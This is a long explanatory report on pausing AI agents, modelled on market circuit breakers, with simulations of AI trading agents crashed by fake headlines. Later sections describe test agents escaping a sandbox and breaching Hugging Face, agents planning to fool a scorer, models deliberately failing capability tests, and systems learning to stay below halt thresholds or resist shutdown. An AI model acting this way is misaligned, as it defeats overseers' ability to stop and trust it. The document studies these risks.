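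Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. They had listed its existing controls and checked that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC 2013). The $460 million loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the settlement did to check their own limits.

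European Union law also gives exchanges a way to stop a firm's trading when the firm fails to do so. An exchange must be able to limit how many orders each member sends per second, suspend a member's access, and operate a "kill functionality" that cancels a member's waiting orders. The exchange can use the kill functionality when a member cannot delete its own orders and asks for help, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. Swift and Bright quote these provisions, which the UK kept after leaving the EU.

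If a faulty program has 500 orders waiting, the exchange can cancel them all, but the program may immediately send 500 more unless the exchange also blocks its access. Neither step reverses completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought before someone intervened.

Knight's router sent orders to several venues, and each venue could block only the orders it received. Knight could have stopped all the orders by disconnecting the router.

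### What each tool requires officials to know

An exchange can halt a market without knowing who caused the problem. In May 2010 the pause in E-mini trading began automatically, while regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the causes. But a market-wide halt also stops everyone who had no part in the problem, including buyers who might have ended the fall.

A kill switch spares those investors, but someone has to know what to disconnect. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router once they knew it was sending the bad orders, without first finding the faulty code. That would have interrupted roughly 1% of trading in listed US shares, compared with about 10% if they had disconnected the whole firm. Disconnecting only the router required knowing more about where the problem was, but still much less than a repair did.

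Cutting off the wrong firm can make matters worse. Suppose five firms supply most of the offers to buy a falling share, and an exchange mistakes the busiest of them for the cause of the fall. If it disconnects that firm, the firm's offers to buy disappear, and the price may fall faster.

Sometimes several firms drive a price move together, so cutting off one won't stop it. In 1987 a kill switch for one portfolio insurer would have left the others selling. In the nickel market, several companies were buying to limit their losses, and blocking one would have trapped it in a losing position without stopping the rest. An exchange can try a kill switch first and halt the market if that fails, but a fast spiral may leave no time for both.

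### Members, identified orders and gateways

Both tools depend on how exchanges control access. Only members can trade directly on the LME. Everyone else trades through a member and must accept the exchange's rules by contract, which is why the exchange could cancel Elliott's trades even though Elliott was not a member.

Exchanges also know which member sent each order. A kill switch needs this information to cancel one firm's orders and leave the rest. The LME used its records to send members lists of the nickel trades they had to reverse.

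Finally, orders pass through a few central systems. A US exchange can stop accepting orders for a share without contacting the millions of people who might want to trade it. On the LME, every completed trade goes through one clearinghouse, which takes the other side of the trade with both the buyer and the seller.

The nickel crisis showed the limits of this control. The FCA found that the largest cause of the price swings was the interaction between exchange trading and large positions held in private contracts, which the exchange could not see. Each of the ten largest short positions was spread across five members on average, so no single member could see how much the company behind it might have to buy. The LME now requires weekly reports of large private positions.

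AI agents often operate without any of these conditions. An agent that books hotel rooms needs no licence, and a hotel may be unable to tell the agent's requests from those of its owner. The agent can also contact hundreds of hotels directly, although cloud companies or payment networks might act as gateways where it could be stopped.

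## Trading halts tested on AI trading agents

AI agents that trade shares are easier to stop than most other agents, because their orders must pass through brokers and exchanges. But existing halts may not trigger in time, and halting trading for everyone may not be the best way to stop the agents.

### The Bank of England's concern

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June 2026 that AI agents responding in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their objectives have drifted from the original ones. She asked whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would restrict or halt all trading if "faulty AI models" caused a collapse. She posed this as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

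The Bank's Financial Policy Committee concluded in November that AI agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Portfolio insurers similarly sped up selling in 1987, even though each was following its strategy as intended.

The Bank is studying such behaviour with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks. Their project puts language models in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. It will compare the models with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the models' decisions more or less alike, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Breeden said the work could also explore safeguards. The project began in June and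 was still under way in late November, with no published results.

Bank of England officials have become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The following spring, the Bank wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

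Collusion differs from the herding that Breeden described, which can happen when agents that read the same news all sell at once without knowing about one another. Colluding agents act together for gain, and may do so while prices look calm.

### How far AI agents trade today

Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms. Business Quarter reported that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. On another question, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy", and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered many kinds of financial work, so these figures do not measure how much trading the agents do. The Financial Policy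 Committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited.

Small investors may be adopting AI trading agents faster. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* that the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026. The number of accounts gives little indication of how much money they hold or how often they trade.

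Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, examined 15 published designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. In the most popular design, TradingAgents, the model takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. Seven of the designs came with code, and none of that code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The code could not send orders to a broker either, so anyone using it for real trading would have to add that, and could add limits at the same time.

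### Three language models and a fake headline

To find out what harm the lack of controls might cause, Wang and Saxena first tested how language models trade. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave a share's recent prices and an investor's holding of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half the descriptions also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to buy, sell or hold.

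DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole holding.

Without the report, the models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes sold in those conditions, but often bought after a fall if the investor had just acquired the shares.

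The models also read four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table gives the share of answers in which each model sold.

| News item | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| False report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
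| Fake tweet in the name of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually held its shares after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report, and nearly always wrote that the news needed confirmation. A careful investor would want this, but Luna was not as cautious about the Emulex press release.

Gemini's answers to the Associated Press tweet suggest that it had memorised the hoax. It sold in only 28% of cases when given the original tweet, which named Barack Obama, but in 96% when Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President". An attacker would write a new hoax, so a model's ability to recognise old ones offers little protection.

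### The simulated market

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a single stock with up to 800 agents. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. It bought, sold or held with the probabilities measured in the first test.

In the simulated market, the share is always worth $100. Value traders know this, so they buy below that price and sell above it. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If someone sells 200 shares a second, the price settles at about $97.50, where the value traders buy 200 a second. In calm conditions, a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. After a volatile minute, the same sale can lower it by up to 60 cents because the market becomes less liquid, as the real market did in 2010.

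The researchers tested three shocks:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches almost all the agents. Without agents, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Without agents, the price falls 2.6%.
- A larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the price falls 9.2% and recovers, much as the market did in 2010. This is the outside crash, because it starts outside the agents.

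They counted a fall of at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash, and ran each combination of shock and agents 50 times.

The fake headline caused a flash crash in 1 of 50 runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 15 of 50 with 150 agents, and 46 of 50 with 200. With 300 or more agents, it caused a crash in every run, whichever model the agents used. The attacker did not need to hack any agent. Someone who had borrowed shares and sold them before posting the headline could have bought them back at the lowest price and kept the difference, at the expense of the agents' owners.

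Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the smaller program sells, but the price fell 9.6% when the agents reacted to the headline and 2.6% when the program sold. The main reason is that the agents sell in about four minutes, while the program takes ten. If almost all the agents sold evenly over those four minutes, the price would settle near $94. It went lower because each agent sold its whole holding in one order, several orders sometimes arrived together, and liquidity shrank as the price swung.

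DeepSeek agents also made the other two shocks worse, because they sold when prices fell. With 400 of them, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents did not deepen it, because they did not trade on prices alone.

The next table shows the average fall with 400 DeepSeek agents under different controls.

| Control | Fake headline | Smaller selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
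| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| A second source must confirm the news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

### Why limit up-limit down missed the headline crash

LULD did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs in which Wang and Saxena tested it with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the five-minute average used to set the price band to fall along with the price.

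Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. The last five minutes then consist of one minute at $100 and four minutes at an average of $96, so the five-minute average is $96.80. The bottom of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without triggering a halt.

The margin is only four cents, so the result depends on details of the rule. Wang and Saxena describe a band that follows the average continuously. The real band moves only when the average has shifted by at least 1%, so in this example it would be slightly higher, and the price would touch it a few seconds before the fall ended. A real pause might therefore have started in some of these runs. But the simulated market resembles a thinly traded share, and many such shares have a 10% band, which is much harder to reach.

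LULD did better in the outside crash. It paused trading twice per run on average, and the agents added 3.7 percentage points to the fall instead of 8.1. The pauses stopped the selling program, but the agents' orders stayed in a queue until trading resumed. A real pause ends with an auction, where new buyers might have bought some of those shares at better prices.

Market-wide circuit breakers would not have helped against the headline, because they are triggered by falls in the S&P 500, which one company's shares hardly move. The limits that brokers must apply under the market access rule might not have stopped the sales either. Each agent here sold about $30,000 of shares that its owner held, so a broker checking the orders one at a time would have found nothing unusual. Knight Capital's router, by contrast, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares that nobody had ordered.

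### Why the order freeze worked

The most effective single control was a ten-minute freeze on the agents' new orders. It began when the price fell within one minute by more than three times the standard deviation of its normal one-minute movements, a measure of how much they vary. The trigger did not use a language model, so the freeze did not have to wait four minutes for an answer.

With the freeze, the headline lowered the price by 1.1% instead of 9.6%, and the agents no longer deepened either of the other shocks.

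The freeze was also far more sensitive than LULD. In this market, three standard deviations is less than 25 cents on a $100 share, so two or three agents selling in the same minute could trigger the freeze. LULD triggers only at a gap of about $5 from the average. The thresholds may explain much of the difference in results, and the experiment does not show how well a freeze would work if it triggered only after a fall of several dollars.

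Another advantage was that the freeze stopped only the agents, so the value traders could keep buying, which brought the price back towards $100. The freeze was therefore a small sector pause, which stops the AI systems in a market but lets everyone else trade. It worked without anyone finding out which agent had started the selling or whether the headline was true.

These results assume that every agent has the freeze. In a real market, some investors would run agents without it, and the freeze would not stop those agents from selling. A broker could apply the freeze to all the agents whose accounts it holds, if it knew which accounts agents controlled.

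### Loss limits and stop-loss orders

The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. Wang and Saxena calculated losses from the broker's prices, so a false price in a news story could not affect the calculation. A second limit capped each agent's holding at 300 shares.

These limits prevented the agents from deepening the outside crash, because agents that had lost 3% could not sell into it. They were less effective against the headline, because the agents started selling before they had lost anything and the limits applied only once the price was down by about 3%. The price fell by 3.6% on average, and 6% of the runs still ended in a flash crash.

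A stop-loss order uses the same information but sells the shares at the threshold instead of keeping them. In the simulation, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half with a stop-loss at 3%. The cause was the same kind of feedback spiral that small investors' stop-loss orders contributed to in 2010, but with hundreds of agents selling at almost the same threshold.

Even with the freeze switched on, the outside crash ended in a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

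A stop-loss can still make sense for one investor who wants to sell before losses grow, but it becomes dangerous when many investors try to sell at the same price. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that an agent stop trading and keep its shares when it reaches its loss limit.

This could trap an investor in a share whose value has fallen, so they also ran a test in which true bad news lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and the agents' owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than investors who had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

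The test favours holding, however, because the value fell only once. If a company's prospects worsened for weeks, an investor whose agent had stopped at a 3% loss might wish it had sold.

### Checking the news

Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash, because the fake report had only one. It made no difference to the other two shocks, in which the agents reacted to prices.

Confirmation is also harder to require with real news than in a simulation, because a second outlet may copy the first within a minute and an agent could count the copy as independent evidence. When the confirmation check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 88% of runs. When the freeze and loss limits were also in place, it caused no flash crashes.

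An agent that checked only the name of the source would probably have accepted all four real hoaxes, because they came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

### False alarms

The freeze also stopped agents when nothing was wrong. In an hour without any shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Gemini agents set it off more often because they bought after small falls, which moved the price more.

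Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, that is about four freezes for DeepSeek and 16 for Gemini. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini agents would be frozen for 24 minutes of every calm hour. By comparison, US shares averaged roughly one LULD pause each in all of 2025.

Raising the threshold from three standard deviations to five reduced the false alarms to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 an hour for Gemini. Combined with the loss limits, the higher threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

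Freezing AI agents unnecessarily does less damage than halting the whole market unnecessarily, because other investors can keep trading and an agent's owner could presumably place an order by hand. But some of the frozen agents are buyers, so a market that relied on Gemini agents to buy after small falls could become less liquid if a freeze kept interrupting them.

### A thin market and simple agents

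The number of agents needed for a crash depends heavily on the market. Wang and Saxena chose settings in which selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. When they doubled the number of value traders, 200 agents no longer caused a headline crash in any run, though 400 still did in every run. In a market five times as deep, causing a headline crash took 1,500 agents.

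Those 1,500 accounts are about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But to crash the share, they would all have to hold around $30,000 of it each, receive the same headline and act on the same model's decisions within about four minutes. Shares in the largest companies are much more liquid, so crashing them would take more agents.

Crashes also depended on how often the agents made decisions. Real agents do not all take four minutes to decide. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 of them caused a headline crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. Faster decisions made crashes worse, and the outside crash reached 35.9% when 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute.

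Giving the agents different personalities did not reliably prevent crashes. Some had instructions to invest like a cautious retiree, others like a day trader or a long-term saver. This almost eliminated the crash with 200 DeepSeek agents, but 400 still crashed the market every time. It created a new problem for Luna, because the agents told to follow price trends sold when prices fell.

The agents mostly followed a table of probabilities instead of querying a model for each decision. To check whether this distorted the results, the researchers had Luna make live decisions after the headline, using prices that its own agents had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and 5 of 5 with 400, the same as with the table.

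The simulated market is easier to stabilize than a real one in some ways, because its value traders know exactly what the share is worth and never run out of money or become too afraid to buy. In May 2010 many buyers withdrew, and in the Korean sell-offs of 2026 buyers stayed away for weeks. A freeze that gives value traders time to act therefore looks more effective in the simulation, where they always come back, than it would in a market where they might not.

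The experiment does not show how agents would react to the controls, because the models did not know that a freeze existed. They based their decisions on the headline, recent prices and their own profit or loss, so no magnet effect could occur. An agent that knew about the freeze might sell at the first hint of bad news, before the others triggered a freeze. Or it might sell a few shares at a time to keep the fall below 25 cents a minute, and still lower the price by several dollars over half an hour.

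Wang and Saxena's results are good evidence that language models can accidentally cause a sudden market fall and that simple rules outside the models can stop it, but they aren't evidence about agents that try to get around those rules.

### Harm that does not look like a crash

AI traders could also harm other investors without a sudden fall in prices. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein shows how AI speculators with good information could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

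An example shows why this would be hard to catch with a halt. Several AI speculators know that a share is worth $50 and start buying it a little at a time. The rising price attracts positive-feedback investors, whose purchases push it up further. After two weeks it reaches $65, and the speculators sell their shares to the latecomers. Over the next month the price drifts back to $50.

Everyone who bought at $65 has lost almost a quarter of their money, but the daily changes average less than 3% on the way up and less than 2% on the way down. If the price moves smoothly, it never gets near the edge of an LULD band, and one stock has little effect on a market-wide index. Wang and Saxena's freeze would probably not trigger either, because it responds only to sharp falls within a minute.

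The speculators in this example plan several steps ahead, which the agents in Wang and Saxena's market cannot do. They would also have a reason to keep the price moving smoothly, since a halt might alarm the investors they hoped to attract. To detect them, a regulator would have to look for accounts that repeatedly bought before the same investors arrived and then sold to them. That requires records of who traded with whom, and perhaps weeks of data, whereas a circuit breaker needs only the latest price.

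## Why a pause works differently on a system that persists and adapts

When a market is short of buyers, a halt can fix much of the problem by giving them time to arrive. But a faulty AI system may be no better after a 15-minute pause, and a system that adapts to the halt rule may never trigger one. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference.

### An illustration in three cases

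Suppose that in a selling spiral, investors want to sell $80 million more in shares than buyers will take, and trading stops for 15 minutes. Every five minutes, new buyers absorb half the remaining excess, so it falls to $40 million, then $20 million, then $10 million when trading resumes. Another 15 minutes would cut it to $1.25 million, but the first 15 minutes provide most of the benefit.

Suppose a faulty update makes a payment agent approve 100 fraudulent payments a minute. Each time the agent runs, an alarm stops it after five minutes, and it restarts 15 minutes later with the same fault. It therefore runs for five minutes in every 20 and approves 1,500 fraudulent payments an hour instead of 6,000.

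If the fault takes T minutes to trip the alarm and each pause lasts P minutes, the share of activity stopped is P/(P + T), which stays below 100% however long the pause. Hour-long pauses would stop 92% of activity if the alarm tripped after five minutes, and 15-minute pauses would stop 94% if it tripped after one.

The 75% also lasts only while the halts keep repeating, at 72 a day. Staff might well switch the alarm off, as the London Metal Exchange's staff switched off their price bands when traders complained. A rule that allowed only two 15-minute halts in a six-and-a-half-hour day, like Levels 1 and 2 of the US market-wide breakers, would stop less than 8% of the activity. If payments wait in a queue and the agent approves them after each restart, the pauses only delay the fraud.

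Suppose a regulator halts any system that does 7 units of harm in a day, and an adaptive system keeps to 6 a day. It would do 180 units of harm in 30 days without triggering a halt. An additional limit of 40 units a month would catch it on the seventh day, when the total reached 42. But a system that also adapted to the monthly limit could do 39 units every month. The thresholds still do some good, because they limit how much harm a system can do in a given period before it is halted.

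| Case | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling spiral | Buyers absorb half the excess every 5 minutes | One-eighth remains after a 15-minute pause |
| Persistent fault | Trips the halt 5 minutes after each restart | Pauses stop 75% of the activity while they keep repeating |
| Adaptive system | Does 6 units of harm a day under a threshold of 7 | 180 units in 30 days and no halt |

If a hotel trains its pricing agent to maximise revenue, the agent may learn to stay below a freeze threshold because a freeze costs revenue. An adaptive system that does this need not be trying to deceive anyone, just as traders aren't when they cause a magnet effect.

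### What a pause can leave in place

Suspending an AI agent does not change the things that shape its behaviour. These include the language model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, any notes and files the agent has saved as a memory, and instructions from its owner and sometimes from other agents. An owner can rewrite a bad instruction in minutes, but removing a bad note means finding every copy, and correcting the weights may take weeks of new training. Investors can change their minds during a trading halt, although South Korea's market halted on consecutive days in July 2026 over the same doubts.

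Activity can also continue outside the halt's coverage. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that developers, cloud companies and users each control part of an agentic system, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. A halted system also leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Suppose a hospital suspends its drug-ordering agent the day after the agent placed next month's orders and told a second agent to negotiate with suppliers. Unless someone intervenes, the deliveries will arrive and the negotiations will continue.

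*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, deals with this by counting a system as shut down only if its subagents (the agents working for it) have stopped too. It also distinguishes an agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. The drug-ordering agent could obey the command to stop and still not count as shut down.

A system's owner will probably test it before restarting it, but the tests can mislead. Perez cites research in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, and notes that models often suspect when a scenario is a test. A system might therefore behave well during testing and misbehave once it is back in use.

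Tests can also miss a fault that no agent is hiding. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. For example, several banks' payment agents could each pass a test alone and still overload a slow network once they all ran together again.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and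 that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys). The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Its security team, helped by its own AI tools, detected and stopped the intrusion, as OpenAI (2026) later confirmed. The team revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents had broken in.

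Hugging Face's defences may not explain all of the decline in activity. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the test runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July, and that the agents had discovered little that was useful to them.

OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, four days after the disclosure. Its staff had found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

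Testing had paused before the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, after which staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over two days it blocked the weaknesses it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

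The interruption closed specific routes but left the conditions that had led agents to look for them. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, and in rare cases agents had learned during training to share information through improvised channels. The company concluded that persistence "is valuable, but can amplify misalignment."

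Stopping every related model also took time. OpenAI halted the tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of models and locked their weights. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. A regulator pausing a whole sector would have to find overlooked versions like this one at many companies.

### Careless persistence and deliberate resistance

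It is debatable whether the agents were resisting human control. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had done what its testers asked and had "not gone rogue" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

Wijk and colleagues' findings are more troubling. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. But their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify their records wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

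A carelessly persistent system continues its task after a restart and tries to get around whatever blocks it, while a deliberately resistant system tries to prevent or escape the halt itself. An owner can often deal with carelessness by correcting the task or limiting what the agent can reach. If the resistance is deliberate, the owner also has to protect the halt mechanism and doubt what the system reports about itself. The July agents knowingly broke rules, but there is little sign that they were trying to avoid a shutdown.

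Most malfunctions may come from carelessness rather than resistance to shutdown. Experiments have produced this resistance in models from several companies, but Perez reports that in more realistic tests it was among the less common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. More typically, an agent drifts from its task through small steps that each look reasonable. In one study Perez describes, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance, early enough for a pause to prevent them. Low rates of resistance offer limited reassurance, though, because a more capable system might resist only when it was likely to succeed.

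### Learners that ignore interruptions

A system could also learn from experience to avoid halts. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which its owner considers more important. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, ignoring travel time, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

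The solution has two parts. When someone presses the stop button, the system overrides the robot's choice of action, for example by making it walk back inside. The robot must then learn in a way that disregards these forced actions.

One common method, Q-learning, already does this. It values an action at r + γ × (the value of the best next action), where r is the immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Going outside keeps its high value because the best next action is still to carry in a box. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the next action the robot actually takes. If that action is a forced return, going outside looks less valuable, and the robot learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa also works if it replaces the forced action in the calculation with one the robot would have chosen.

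The proofs for these two methods assume that the reward is correct, that the world has a finite number of possible states, and that the robot can reach all of them and keep trying every action. The last assumption means the stop button must sometimes fail during learning, because a robot that always had to turn back at the door would never learn what was outside. The chance that the button works can approach 100% only gradually, which an owner could accept in a simulation but hardly in a hospital.

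Orseau and Armstrong left open what happens when an agent knows about an interruption in advance, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. A published halt threshold gives similar notice. They were also unsure whether their approach would extend to policy-search methods, which include much of the reinforcement learning developers now use on language models. A language model could also read about a halt rule and plan around it without experiencing a halt.

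### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that understands its off switch and has a plan, but does not know whether a human would like the result. The robot's only objective is to give the human what the human wants. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Switching off has a value of zero (*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, 2017).

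Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human approves a good plan and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone because the human has information the robot lacks.

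This result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's good judgement. A robot that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by bypassing a human who is wrong more than 40% of the time. For a robot that is 95% sure of its plan, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it does better by bypassing a human who is wrong more than 5% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also found that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

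The argument is weaker for automatic halts. In the game, the robot waits because the human will judge its plan, but a circuit breaker trips without anyone judging the plan. A sector pause also stops systems that are working properly, so to a system confident in its own work, it resembles a human who often makes the wrong choice. The game also assumes a robot that aims to satisfy human wishes, so it offers little reassurance about a misaligned system.

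### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that can make someone more likely to press their shutdown button, make a press less likely, or leave the button alone. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, Thornley's first theorem is that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause a press.

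Suppose an agent assigns a value of 100 to staying on and 40 to shutting down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 10% chance that someone presses it, and the average value is 94. If it interferes and cuts that chance to 2%, the average is 98.8. The agent will therefore interfere unless doing so reduces the value by more than the 4.8 it gains.

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same whatever options are available, that it plans by reasoning backwards from the final outcome, and that it does not mind tampering with the button as such. Perez adds that Thornley's three theorems together show a trade-off, since patience and the ability to discriminate among options make an agent more useful but can strengthen its incentive to interfere. The theorems may describe today's language models poorly, because these models often make inconsistent choices, but they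 would fit systems that pursued goals more consistently.

A short pause gives an agent much less reason to interfere than a permanent shutdown does. If the agent values a 15-minute pause at 99, the same interference gains it only 0.08. But if it expects its owner to use the pause to replace it, the pause may be as unwelcome as a shutdown. A pause is useful because it allows for repair, but the prospect of repair also gives a goal-directed system a reason to avoid the pause.

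A heavy penalty for disobedience would not fully solve this. If the penalty for evading shutdown is 1,000 points, an agent will still evade it for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), therefore put the shutdown command ahead of every other goal, whatever a task is worth. They want an agent that shuts down safely on command, neither blocks nor forces the command, and otherwise works effectively. Perez notes that their solution still requires surrounding systems that can cope safely when the agent stops.

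Vincent Conitzer proposes the opposite, an agent whose main goal is to be off. In Perez's account, a weak agent of this kind cannot shut itself down and does useful work instead, while one strong enough to defeat its containment switches itself off. This resembles a circuit breaker that trips when the agent becomes too capable, but it protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

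### Using a pause to make repairs

A pause can work even if the system would resist it. Perez explains that a model can only produce a request, such as to send an email, and that an ordinary program with access to the email account has to carry it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke its credentials, close the account or cut the connection, regardless of what the model produces.

The pause then gives staff time to find the cause, remove the agent's access or replace the model. Suppose repairing the faulty payment agent takes 40 minutes from the first alarm. If the agent keeps running, it approves fraudulent payments for 45 minutes, including the five before the alarm. Repeated 15-minute pauses reduce that total to 15 minutes. If staff have the authority to keep the agent off until they finish the repair, the total falls to five.

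Staff may not need to understand the whole problem before they act. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its systems and revoked the stolen credentials before it knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. But revoking access works only if it is complete. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the internal software service.

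Stopping a system must not destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Perez describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave the stranger administrator privileges. An owner would have needed those files to investigate, so a stop command should leave records intact. It should also require proof of the sender's identity.

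People also have to recognise when a pause is necessary and use it well. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the company took its software service offline on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' message board mattered. They used the pause to fix the service but did not change the unsolvable tasks or the model's persistence.

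## Designs and legal powers for pausing AI across a sector

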